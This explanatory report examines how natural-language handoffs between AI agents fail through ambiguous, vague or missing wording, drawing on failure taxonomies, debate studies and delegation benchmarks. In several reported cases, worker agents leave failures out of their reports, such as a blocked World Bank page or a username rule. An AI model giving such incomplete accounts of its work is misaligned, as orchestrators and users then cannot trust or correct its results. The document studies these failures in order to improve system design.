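# Ambiguity and misunderstanding in natural-language handoffs between AI agents

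## What a handoff between AI agents is and how its wording can fail

AI agents often pass work to one another, usually in ordinary prose. An agent here is a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue and answer text) that works towards a goal in steps, using tools and acting on the results. A handoff is any point at which one agent continues from a message that another agent wrote. The receiver often has little other information, so a word with two meanings or a figure that the sender left out can lead to a wrong purchase or a misdirected email. The person who asked for the work may not see the message or the mistake.

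### Agents, orchestrators and context windows

Tools separate an agent from a plain chatbot. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation between agents, describes tool use as a loop. The model writes a structured request that names an operation, such as reading a file or sending an email, and gives the details the operation needs. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input text, and the model then proposes its next step. The order of steps depends on what the model has read so far, including messages from other agents, and not on a preset sequence, so one loosely worded message can affect a whole series of actions.

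In larger systems, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and assigns the parts to workers, which many products call subagents. A brief is a message that assigns work to a worker. A report is a message in which an agent passes on results or unfinished work. A worker may also divide its own part and write further briefs.

At any moment, a model can take into account only what fits in its context window. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likens the window to working memory in its documentation page *Context windows*. The window holds the standing instructions, the conversation so far, tool descriptions and results, and the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about the length of several long novels. But accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

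Each agent has its own context window, so two agents can run on the same model, with the same general knowledge and the same tendencies in interpreting text, and still have quite different information about the task.

### Why the worker sees only the brief

Designers often choose not to have an orchestrator copy its whole conversation to every worker. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a user who wants the release years of five books. If a single agent searches for each book in turn, every search can bring in several web pages, and by the fifth book its context window still holds all the pages it read about the first four. An orchestrator can instead give each book to a separate worker and get back only a year. This keeps the context windows short, which saves computation, and prevents the pages about one book from distracting an agent that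 is searching for another.

Isolation has other benefits. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, lists parallel work, specialised instructions and limits on tools, so that a worker checking a document can read it but not alter it. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, adds independent judgement: a reviewer who sees finished code without the builder's explanations has no earlier decision to defend. The slides recommend giving such a reviewer "evidence, not history". However, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises against delegating when each step needs the previous step's full output, or when the task is small.

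In Anthropic's system, the worker's context window starts with its own standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, the brief and, in most set-ups, a file of notes about the project. It does not include the user's conversation with the orchestrator or the orchestrator's search results and standing instructions. The orchestrator can pass information to the worker only through the brief, so Anthropic tells developers to put file paths, error messages and decisions directly into it. Developers can instead use a "fork", a worker that starts with a copy of the conversation so far.

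### Assigning, transferring and reporting

A brief can be very short. Docker's *Multi-Agent Systems*, documentation for a software company's toolkit, shows an orchestrator assigning a programming job in two lines, one for the task (create a login service for users) and one for the expected output (working code in the language Go, with tests). The worker does the job in a separate session, and the orchestrator waits for the result before continuing. Two lines may be enough if the project's files already specify how users should log in, but otherwise the worker has to decide.

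Transferring a conversation is a different arrangement, and Docker and OpenAI reserve the word "handoff" for it. For example, a customer-service agent may find that a caller wants money back and pass the caller to a refunds agent, which then answers the caller directly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* bases the choice between the two arrangements on which agent is responsible for the reply to the user. What the receiving agent can read matters more for wording. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent receives the entire history by default, but the developer can set a filter that removes part of it. If a word near the end of the conversation is unclear, an agent with the full history may find it explained near the beginning.

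When the worker reports back, the orchestrator is the one missing context. It has not seen the failed page loads or doubtful results that the worker saw, and it receives only the worker's final message. If that message contains no suppliers, the orchestrator cannot tell whether the worker searched and found none or never managed to search.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as work. A brief therefore has to convey constraints, or limits on what the receiver may do, and the receiver has to be able to tell a constraint from a fact or a preference.

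### One request, from wish to report

An invented example illustrates the stages. A firm builds vending machines and keeps them stocked with snacks. Two clients, a hospital and a university, have both ordered machines and asked who the firm's suppliers will be. A manager tells an orchestrator about a shortage of microcontrollers, the small processors on the machines' control boards, and then writes: "Find suppliers for the chips we need, keep it under budget, and send the shortlist to the client once legal is happy."

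The first stage is what the manager wants: microcontrollers within a particular budget, and a list that goes to the hospital after the firm's lawyers have approved it in writing. The manager leaves much of this out of the written request. The error at this stage is *incomplete expression*, and the user makes it before any agent acts.

Next the orchestrator interprets the request, and the possible error is *misunderstanding*. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request. The agent pays some overdue tickets, but "handle" could equally have meant rejecting the request or asking the user first.

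The orchestrator then writes a brief, which it can *distort* by leaving something out or adding something. Even if it has understood that the manager means microcontrollers, it may write "find chip suppliers", because the remark about the shortage is in its own context window and the phrase therefore seems complete. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same mistake in human organisations, where an experienced person overestimates what a junior colleague knows and under-specifies the request. Additions can do as much harm. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' cases, the task clearly asked for the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, but the orchestrator's brief asked for the year of the most notable film of that name.

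When the worker reads the brief, the main risk is *misreading*. This resembles the orchestrator's misunderstanding, but the worker has poorer evidence. A worker whose project notes are mostly about restocking machines could reasonably misread "chips" as potato chips. The result would be useless, even though neither agent did anything very foolish.

The worker may also understand the handoff but act on it wrongly, which is an *execution error*. She and colleagues describe an agent that is told to request $30 from someone called Daniel but picks the tool that sends him money. Choosing the right tool but filling in the wrong details is also an execution error. For example, a worker could know that the list should go to the hospital but enter the university's address.

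The report comes last, and its error is *misreporting*, either by a false statement or by an omission. Stojanovska and colleagues describe a worker that could not open a World Bank web page because the site blocked automated readers. The worker did not mention this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In the vending-machine case, a worker might write "legal has the shortlist", and the orchestrator might take that to mean legal had approved it. A good report can also fail if its reader rejects it. When a worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, the orchestrator relied on its own recollection of the date, 2022, and concluded that the worker was wrong.

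*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate to agents, likewise separates interpreting and planning from acting and from reporting, and notes that an agent can depart from the user's wishes at any of these stages. Separating the stages helps in choosing a fix. If the university receives a list of snack wholesalers, that outcome alone does not show which stage failed, and a more careful brief would not prevent a mistyped address.

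### Five defects in one sentence

An expression is ambiguous, in the strict sense, when it has two or more distinct meanings and the context does not settle which one the writer meant. "Chips" is ambiguous in a brief that merely repeats the word without the context from the manager's conversation that settles its meaning.

"The client" has an ambiguous reference because the firm has two clients, even though the meaning of the word "client" is clear. Scholars disagree about whether this counts as ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) says of a similar case, "Jane's sister" when Jane has several sisters, that people loosely call it ambiguous. The linguist Massimo Poesio, in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, treats referential ambiguity as a separate class alongside the ambiguity of words. Poesio's usage seems more helpful for handoffs, since with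 either kind of ambiguity the worker has to choose among a few definite candidates.

"Shortlist" is vague because its one relevant meaning, a small selection of preferred candidates, has no sharp boundary. Four suppliers make a shortlist and ninety do not, but fifteen might or might not. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity from vagueness by the reader's task. The reader of an ambiguous term chooses among separate meanings, while the reader of a vague term already knows the meaning and decides whether a particular case fits it. A term can be both ambiguous and vague. Once "chips" is understood to mean electronics, someone still has to decide whether a ready-made board with a processor on it counts.

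"Under budget" is underspecified, meaning that it omits something the receiver needs in order to choose the right action, in this case the budget figure. The phrase is neither ambiguous nor especially vague, because a budget is a ceiling on spending and "under" is plain. As She and colleagues point out, whether a request is underspecified depends on the context as well as the words. If the worker can open the firm's budget file, the phrase may be sufficient.

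"Once legal is happy" is the most troublesome phrase of the five. The manager means that nothing may be sent before the lawyers approve, but a reader could take it as a remark about timing from someone who expects no difficulty. The words fit either reading, just as "the cops are coming" can be a statement or a warning (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It is also unclear whether the lawyers must sign something or merely not object, and whether the condition applies only to the sending or to the whole job. A mistake here does more harm than a mistake about the length of the list, because an email can't be taken back once a client has read it.

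### Why the remedies differ

*LHAW* (2026), a paper on tasks with missing information, separates requests that have several valid readings from requests that lack critical information. In the first case each reading can lead to a different and potentially complete answer. In the second the agent cannot succeed until it acquires what is missing. (Contract lawyers draw a related line between interpreting words and filling gaps.)

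The sender can resolve an ambiguity by stating the intended meaning. A worker that notices the ambiguity can also ask a closed question, such as "processors or snacks?", which the sender can answer in one word. Including more of the earlier conversation in the handoff often helps too. The hard part is noticing the ambiguity, because a worker that has picked the wrong reading can still produce tidy, finished work.

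Choosing an interpretation cannot supply the missing budget, because the sentence doesn't contain the number. The worker has to ask for it, find it in a file, apply a standing rule or stop. If the worker treats the gap as an ambiguity and picks the most plausible interpretation, it ends up inventing a figure.

Vague terms need a different kind of decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which sense they meant, but cannot settle a borderline case that way. The manager may never have had a number of suppliers in mind, so asking what "shortlist" meant might not get an answer. Asking how many names to send would, although the manager would only then be choosing the number. The sender can also tell the worker to use its own judgement. A repair to the wording about the lawyers' approval has to specify what counts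 as approval, which action must wait for it and what the worker should do if it never comes.

| Wording in the request | Defect | Wording a worker could act on |
|---|---|---|
| "the chips we need" | ambiguous word | microcontrollers for the control board, as in the attached parts list |
| "the client" | ambiguous reference | the hospital's purchasing office |
| "the shortlist" | vague term | three to five suppliers, cheapest first |
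| "under budget" | missing value | at most $40,000 in total, delivery included |
| "once legal is happy" | condition of unclear force | send nothing until the legal department approves the list in writing; if no approval comes by Friday, stop and report |

A brief doesn't need to settle every open point. "Find suppliers" leaves the worker free to choose where to look, and the manager probably wants that. Fixing every detail would also use up the context window space that delegation was meant to save. According to the UT Austin slides, specific instructions need not be long. Their example of a poor brief asks the worker to research a subject, report what matters and "be thorough". The better version names the sources to use, asks for at most five claims with a supporting passage for each, and tells the worker when to stop.

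The message format can solve part of this problem. A form with a required budget field would reveal the missing number before the worker began, which is one attraction of the message standards that engineers have designed for agents. But the form would still accept an ambiguous word like "chips" in the product field.

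## What 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems show

Unclear wording is only one way a group of agents can fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures in more than 1,600 traces, the complete text records of individual runs, to find out which were common. They used labels for 14 types of failure. About a tenth of the labels plainly concern what one agent told or asked another. Half have little to do with wording, and the rest may or may not involve it.

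### Seven systems and how experts read them

The traces come from seven frameworks, or ready-made designs for multi-agent systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with separate agents for jobs such as design, programming and testing. HyperAgent also works on software, using a planner that directs three specialised agents. In AppWorld, a supervisor (an orchestrator in this report's terms) directs agents that each operate one app, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a toolkit that the researchers ran mainly on mathematics problems. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose systems. In the six frameworks with published failure rates, the share of tasks that failed ranged from 41% (AG2) to 87% (AppWorld). The frameworks were tested on different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

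Experts first read about 150 traces from five of the frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They used grounded theory, which meant starting without a fixed list of failures. They noted whatever had gone wrong, compared notes, grouped similar cases and continued until new traces revealed no new types of failure.

Three readers then checked whether they could apply the types consistently. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

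κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94% of decisions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.88. On the first five traces, the readers' kappa was only 0.24. After they rewrote the definitions, it was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on five more. The study's headline figure of 0.88 equals the average of those last two rounds. That figure is high, but it comes from very few traces, and the readers had just worked out the definitions together. On the two frameworks they had held back, kappa was 0.79.

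A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled most of the 1,600 traces using the definitions and some examples. On the last five expert-labelled traces, it matched the experts on 94% of decisions. Most failure types are absent from most traces, however, so a labeller can score well by usually answering "absent". Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it marked was wrong. The shares for rare types are therefore very rough.

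### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri and colleagues did not sort the types by their connection to wording. The last column below does so, going by their definitions.

| Group | Type of failure | Share of labels | Could wording be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Not following the task's requirements | 11.8% | sometimes |
| | Not keeping to the assigned role | 1.5% | sometimes |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% | rarely |
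| | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% | rarely |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | sometimes |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | rarely |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | yes |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | sometimes |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% | yes |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | yes |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | rarely |
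| Checking the result | Stopping too early | 6.2% | sometimes |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% | rarely |
| | Wrong checks | 9.1% | rarely |

These figures are shares of labels, and a run can have several labels. The 6.8% for clarification is therefore not the share of runs that failed because an agent didn't ask.

Published summaries give different figures because the researchers revised their paper. The table uses version 3, the latest, from October 2025. It puts 44.2% of labels in the system design group, 32.3% in misalignment between agents and 23.5% in checking. Version 2, from April 2025, covered about 200 traces and gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the same groups. One diagram in that version still showed an older set of 37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* still quoted the April 2025 figures in June 2026. Some individual types changed proportionally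 much more than the groups. Between versions 2 and 3, not asking for clarification fell from 11.7% to 6.8%, while ignoring another agent's input rose from 0.2% to 1.9%. The shares evidently depend a good deal on which runs are included.

The name of the first group has changed as well. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, listed 18 types of failure in four groups and called the first "specification ambiguities and misalignment". The name became "specification issues" in April 2025 and is now "system design issues". The newest name fits best because the largest type in the group is repeating finished steps, which Cemri and colleagues trace to rigid rules about which agent takes the next turn. The figure of 42% for "specification issues" therefore covers more than failures caused by unclear instructions.

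### A failed login

One AppWorld trace illustrates the types that do concern language. The supervisor told an agent in charge of a phone app to log in, and gave it a password and an email address to use as the username. The phone agent opened the app's instructions, which described the username as the account's phone number. It entered the email address anyway, and the app rejected the login. The phone agent then reported that the login details were incorrect and asked for the right username and password, without mentioning that the username should be a phone number. The supervisor did not ask what was wrong with the details, more attempts failed in the same way, and the task was never finished.

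Cemri and colleagues label this as withholding information. The label suggests intent, but the trace contains no sign of it, and the phone agent may not have connected the instructions with the rejection. There were at least three errors: the brief contained a wrong value, the phone agent used it despite having the correct rule in its context window, and its report left the rule out. The supervisor would have struggled to write a better brief because it had not seen the app's instructions. Fixing the report would have been easier, since one sentence saying that the username must be a phone number would probably have been enough.

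The same symptom can have different causes. If an orchestrator lacks a fact, the worker may have left it out, the orchestrator may have ignored it, or the system may have dropped it from a long conversation. Cemri and colleagues found that some failure types with similar symptoms often occur together, with correlations up to 0.63, and warn that an automatic labeller may confuse them.

The taxonomy also has no failure type for ambiguity. Suppose the worker in the vending-machine example reads "chips" as snacks and returns a list of food wholesalers. A labeller could record a failure to follow the task, a failure to ask, a drift from the task or an incorrect check by the orchestrator. Each label would be defensible, but none would identify the two meanings of "chips" as the cause. A careless brief can also go unlabelled, because the taxonomy leaves out inefficiency. In another AppWorld run,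 the supervisor and the Spotify agent took ten rounds to fetch ten songs, although the Spotify agent could have fetched them all in one action.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined traces with labels from the second group, misalignment between agents. They looked for cases where one agent acted without taking account of what another knew, believed or intended, and where the trace made a better action clear. Of the 242 traces they coded, 39 (16%) met the test. In one, a programming agent wrote a time of day in a format that the scheduling software did not accept, and the testing agent should have checked the format first. Of the other traces, 146 did not fit, 36 had no partner whose knowledge could matter, and 21 were open to more than one reading. They had also set aside 258 of the 423 traces in their initial inventory, all from mathematics problems, because the "other agent" in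 them was a program that only ran code. The result suggests that many failures labeled as misalignment between agents are not misunderstandings, but 16% is not a good estimate for agents in general, because 217 of the 242 traces came from MetaGPT and the test was strict.

The collection may also under-represent the handoffs of most interest here. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), its failure types come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, so the receiver may still be able to find a fact that a message left out. The same paper argues that three types (repeating steps, losing earlier conversation and restarting it) do not arise when each agent has its own context. Together they make up about a fifth of the labels. The claim seems too strong for repetition. In Stojanovska and colleagues' case, the orchestrator kept asking for a blocked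 World Bank page because its worker had a separate context and had not reported the block.

### Attempts at repair

The closest the study comes to testing wording is a single case. The researchers asked ChatDev for a "standard" version of the word game Wordle with a daily five-letter word, and ChatDev wrote a program that used a small fixed list. They then asked explicitly for a game without a fixed word bank that would choose a new word at random each day. ChatDev used a fixed list again and introduced new bugs. Cemri and colleagues conclude that ChatDev's design was at fault, not just the request. That is plausible, but the second request was also incomplete, because it did not specify a source for the words.

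The larger trials changed the system but kept the user's request and the underlying model the same. On a set of small programming tasks, ChatDev originally succeeded 25% of the time. Clearer descriptions of each agent's role raised this by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra step that compared the finished program with the task's overall aim raised it by 15.6 points. These gains are three and five more working programs out of 32, so the difference between the two changes could easily be luck. Even with the extra step, more than half of the programs failed. AG2 already solved about 84% of a set of school mathematics problems, and a rewritten prompt added about five points.

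The extra check addressed a weakness in ChatDev's existing reviewing agents, which tended to look at whether code compiled or had comments. One chess program passed every review but still accepted illegal moves.

None of these trials varied the messages that agents sent each other. The role descriptions are standing instructions that the designer writes once. To show that a vague brief causes failures, an experimenter would have to give matched workers vague and precise versions of the same brief and compare the results. Labelling finished runs cannot replace that experiment. The labels also do not show how often briefs are incomplete when nothing goes wrong. Other researchers have measured this directly by comparing briefs with what the orchestrator knew.

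The models are old too. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, and none is newer than early 2025. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures, because even organisations of capable people fail when their structure is poor. Their trials show that design matters for a given model, but not how many of the failures a much stronger model would still make. The shares in the table should therefore not be taken to describe current systems.

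*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same failure types to runs with more recent models. Wrong checks, where an agent approves a faulty result, separated failed from successful runs better than any other type. They appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Mistakes that debates fail to correct

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also points to correction, but it studies debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise. The team ran 7,300 tasks, from medical questions to programming, usually with three, five or seven agents and at most five rounds. They classified the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A language model again did most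 of the labelling, and its detailed labels matched human judgement fairly well on a sample of 200 debates (F1 score 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match).

Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. A recovery failure occurs when a group has a chance to fix an error, such as a disagreement or a correction, but does not reach or keep the better-supported answer. The researchers also examined 500 multi-round debates that had ended correctly and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, and errors in using evidence were also nearly equally common in the two groups. The groups differed much more in whether agents repaired their errors. Recovery failures occurred in 37% of successes and 94% of comparable failures, and agents persisted with a wrong view of the question after a correction in 8% of successes and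 60% of failures.

Two problems make these numbers somewhat less reliable. A debate that ends with the right answer has, almost by definition, recovered from its errors, so the recovery label partly restates the outcome. The label for approving a faulty result has the same problem. The labelling instructions also differed. For failed debates, the model was told to explain the failure, while for successful ones it listed errors without knowing the outcome. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that the second method picked up more minor problems, so they interpret only large gaps. But the difference in instructions also affects the equal rates, because the failed debates may have contained more reasoning errors than the labels record.

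Their counts of actual answers avoid both problems. On the six sets of questions that did not involve programming, the initial majority was wrong in about 61% of debates, and only a third of those groups ended up with the right answer. When the initial majority was right, the group kept its answer about nine times in ten. So debates are indeed bad at correcting mistakes. But over 90% of the wrong final answers came from groups whose initial majority was wrong, so preventing that first mistake would have helped as much as repairing it. The study also shows that a system that only tries to prevent mistakes will let most of the remaining ones through.

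Access to information made more difference than the make-up of the group. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, giving agents supporting evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. This result is more reliable than the label counts because the researchers compared set-ups on the same questions. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly improve performance.

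Delegation offers fewer chances to correct an error than debate. Every debater starts with the original question and sees the others' reasons, and one who interprets the question differently usually gives a different answer, which the others can challenge. A worker often has no other agent on the same job to challenge it. The orchestrator also cannot safely rely on the worker's confidence, because in the debates, agents' stated confidence rose more when the final answer was wrong than when it was right, and it ended near 90%.

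For the same reason, the low rates of misunderstanding in debates are weak evidence about handoffs. Pitre and colleagues found agents working from different interpretations in only 98 of the 3,211 failed debates, and poor sharing of information in 29. Differences of interpretation were also among the easier errors to correct. In a debate over the vending-machine request, an agent that chose snacks would have read the others' objections in the second round, but a single worker would have had no objections to read.

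## Briefs that leave out what the worker needs

The companies that build agents ran into incomplete briefs before researchers measured the problem. Two of them published advice in June 2025, one recommending fuller briefs and the other arguing that no brief is full enough.

### Two answers from June 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which an orchestrator sends several workers to search the web at once and then combines what they find. At first the orchestrator wrote short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and workers misread the task or repeated one another's searches. With that brief, one worker looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The wording was clear enough, but the brief didn't specify a period or divide the work, so each worker decided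 for itself what to cover.

Anthropic then required each brief to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. UT Austin's *Orchestration patterns*, another set of course slides, calls this a "four-field contract" and counts a budget among the boundaries. In the vending-machine example, the boundaries might be a $40,000 limit and an instruction not to contact either client. The list makes it harder to forget a whole category of information, but the orchestrator still has to work out which facts belong in each one.

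Anthropic did not publish a separate test of the longer briefs. According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, the multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on internal research tasks. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of the briefs, because it compares whole systems and the multi-agent one used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

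In the same week, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, quotes its two principles: "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", and actions carry implicit decisions, which produce bad results when they conflict. Suppose the orchestrator in the vending-machine example has looked at a dozen suppliers and dropped those with long delivery times, without recording that decision as a rule. A worker that continues the search from a brief may put the slow suppliers back on the list.

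*Cognition / Devin*, a summary of Cognition's principles, recounts the company's example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One worker misreads its part and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game. Copying the user's original request into both briefs would not be enough, because the orchestrator's earlier tool calls and choices also affect what each part should look like.

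Even workers given the full history can lack information they need. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Cognition's Walden Yan, explains that parallel workers can all read everything the orchestrator did and still choose different styles or write the same code twice, because they can't see what the others are deciding at that moment.

The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) observes that tasks that mainly involve reading are easier to divide than tasks that involve writing. If two research workers describe a shortage differently, the orchestrator can reconcile the descriptions afterwards, but two pieces of code based on different assumptions may not run together. Anthropic warned in its own account that its design was poorly suited to most coding tasks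 and to other work in which every agent needs the same context.

Cognition revised its position in April 2026, when Yan wrote that a narrower class of multi-agent systems works. In these systems, several agents contribute ideas or criticism "while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production* reports that by then Cognition also ran hierarchies of agents on week-long programming tasks, although training models to communicate and delegate well remained difficult. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, from the same month, recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work.

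### A field name that never reached the worker

Neither company counted how often its briefs left something out. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) counted such omissions for one kind of detail. In the benchmark, models build agents for businesses, such as one that checks documents for breaches of company policy. An orchestrator interviews a simulated business user, explores the data and then delegates the programming to a worker. The worker receives a task and some context, both as free text. Each new brief starts a new conversation, although files from earlier jobs remain in a shared workspace.

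Most omissions are hard to detect afterwards, because nobody can list everything a good brief would have included. A missing field name is easier to detect, because the text can be searched for it. The orchestrator's standing instructions specified that the contents of attached documents would arrive in a field called "file_data". If the finished program never mentions that name, it cannot read the documents.

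The researchers checked 292 builds by seven models for this name and for the names of the fields that the program had to return. When a program got one wrong, they looked for the source of the error:

- The orchestrator had the name but did not put it in any brief (a handoff loss).
- The orchestrator never obtained the name from the user.
- The brief contained the name, but the worker still made a mistake.

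Handoff loss occurred in 29 of the 292 builds (9.9%) and always involved the attachment field. The 25 cases of errors in the returned fields had other causes. In 19 of them, the orchestrator had never asked the user for the names, so a better brief could not have helped.

Leaving out a name can look harmless. In one case, the orchestrator, running on Claude Opus 4.8, told the worker that "the document text is whatever is in the input", without naming the field that held it. The worker wrote a program that looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64". These were reasonable guesses, but all were wrong, so the program never read the documents it was supposed to review.

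The true rate of handoff loss is probably well above 9.9%. If the orchestrator mentioned the field only after the worker had written the code, the researchers counted the case as the worker's mistake. They also could not count lost business rules, user answers or test conditions. The 292 builds include those from three of the seven tasks that had neither kind of field to check, which lowers the rate further. In the three tasks with attachments, the loss rate was 23%.

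Of the 29 losses, 24 came from the compliance task, where they affected more than half of the 42 builds. Only one came from the customer-call summary task, which used the same field. The likely reason is that the customer-call specification repeated the instruction to decode "file_data", while the compliance specification had no section on the interface. The orchestrator had the field name in both tasks, but passed it on far more reliably when the task description also included it.

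Compliance builds that lost the field scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the others. The omission may not explain the whole difference, because weaker models lost the field more often and probably wrote worse programs in other respects. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 builds and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did. The gap was smaller between two builds by the same model, though this is only one pair. The Opus 4.8 build described above scored 0.37, and another, whose brief told the worker to decode the file data, scored 0.50.

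Srivastava and colleagues also ran three of the models in their makers' own coding tools, where the same agent reads the interface file and writes the program. None of these builds failed to read an attachment. The researchers plan to give the worker the interface specification as a file, so that the orchestrator no longer has to paraphrase it. They suspect that other lost context also lowers scores, and note that Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 55.7% in their own system. This is weak evidence, because Claude Code used more tokens, and Opus 5 did better in the researchers' system when both systems ran without a self-testing step.

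An orchestrator also can't pass on requirements it never learned. The best model, Opus 5, obtained 65% of the requirements that the simulated user would have revealed if asked, while human participants obtained 83%. When the task description included all the requirements from the start, scores rose by 7 to 20 points in all four comparisons, but the researchers did not test whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between builds.

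### Delegations without the material

An office brief may omit a document or a preparatory step. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent had its own memory and could use only its department's systems and some shared ones, such as email. A personnel agent that needed a change to a help article therefore had to ask the agent responsible for articles. The best of 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the benchmark's 300 tasks.

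The researchers describe several delegations that reached the right agent without the necessary material. In one, an agent asked a colleague to work on an article but did not include the text. The colleague asked for it, and the first agent ended its work without replying. In another, a developer agent asked a testing agent to edit a file on a branch (a separate working copy of the code) that did not exist yet. The developer later created the branch but never repeated the request. A third agent was supposed to copy database code from a shared drive, but it did not fetch the code and created a file containing only a placeholder comment.

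The designers had checked that an agent could recover every value the reference solution needed from the user's instruction, so when a later agent lacked one, an earlier agent had usually failed to pass it on. The article specialist, often last in the chain, was the weakest of the operational roles. Its pass rate was considerably higher when it started the task itself and could read the instruction directly.

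Yu and colleagues do not count these omissions, so the cases show what happens but not how often. They argue that handoffs are the main bottleneck, because individual agents often did their own part correctly more than 80% of the time while far fewer whole tasks succeeded. But part of that gap would exist even if every brief were perfect, because a task passes only if every agent passes. If four agents each succeed 85% of the time, independently, all four succeed only 52% of the time.

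### Failed searches that the orchestrator cannot see

Workers can also leave out information when they report back. Stojanovska and colleagues, whose example of a blocked World Bank page appeared earlier, measured how delegation affects simple factual research. They asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, economic growth rates and the launch years of products. The facts dated from both before and after the models' training cutoffs.

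In one set-up, a single agent with web search answered some of the questions. In the others, only workers could search, and the orchestrator either had to delegate every item or could answer some from memory. The table gives the average share of correct answers. Its last column covers items for which a website had refused access to a page.

| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts | After a blocked page |
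|---|---|---|---|
| No web search | 53% | 1% | – |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% | 73% |
| Delegation required | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Delegation optional | 74% | 64% | 52% |

On average, delegation made little difference for older facts but lowered scores by about ten points for newer ones. The effect varied widely between models. On growth rates for 2025, GPT-5 fell from 89% as a single agent to 35% when it had to delegate, while the small model Qwen3-30B did better with required delegation in six of eight comparisons.

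Blocked pages widen the gap to about 20 points. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site, whereas an orchestrator learns of it only if the worker mentions it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. The delegated set-ups ran into more blocked pages, perhaps on harder items, and had different search limits. A single agent looking up five books could divide ten searches and fifteen page visits among them as it liked, using attempts left over from easy books on a difficult one. Each worker had only two searches and three visits.

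The researchers also told workers to report every page they could not open. On the 2025 growth rates, GPT-5 gained eight or nine points and GPT-OSS-120B lost about as many. Each result is based on 30 questions, with a margin of error of around ten points, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect. Even with the added instruction, the GPT-5 set-ups stayed below 52%, so unreported pages are evidently not the only problem, at least for that model.

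Additions to the brief also caused problems. GPT-5 often specified what kind of work a title referred to, as when it called the novel *The Calamity Club* a film. When it was required to delegate, 93% of these additions were correct for older books but only 6% for books published after its training data ended. When GPT-5 worked as a single agent, it also added wrong details to its searches for new books, but less often, and it could see the results and correct itself.

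### Two budgets behind one brief

These experiments show that models leave out information, but not whether a more capable worker could make up for the omissions. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives a mathematical condition under which no worker can. If two situations look identical to the worker but require different actions, any fixed way of responding must be wrong in at least one of them.

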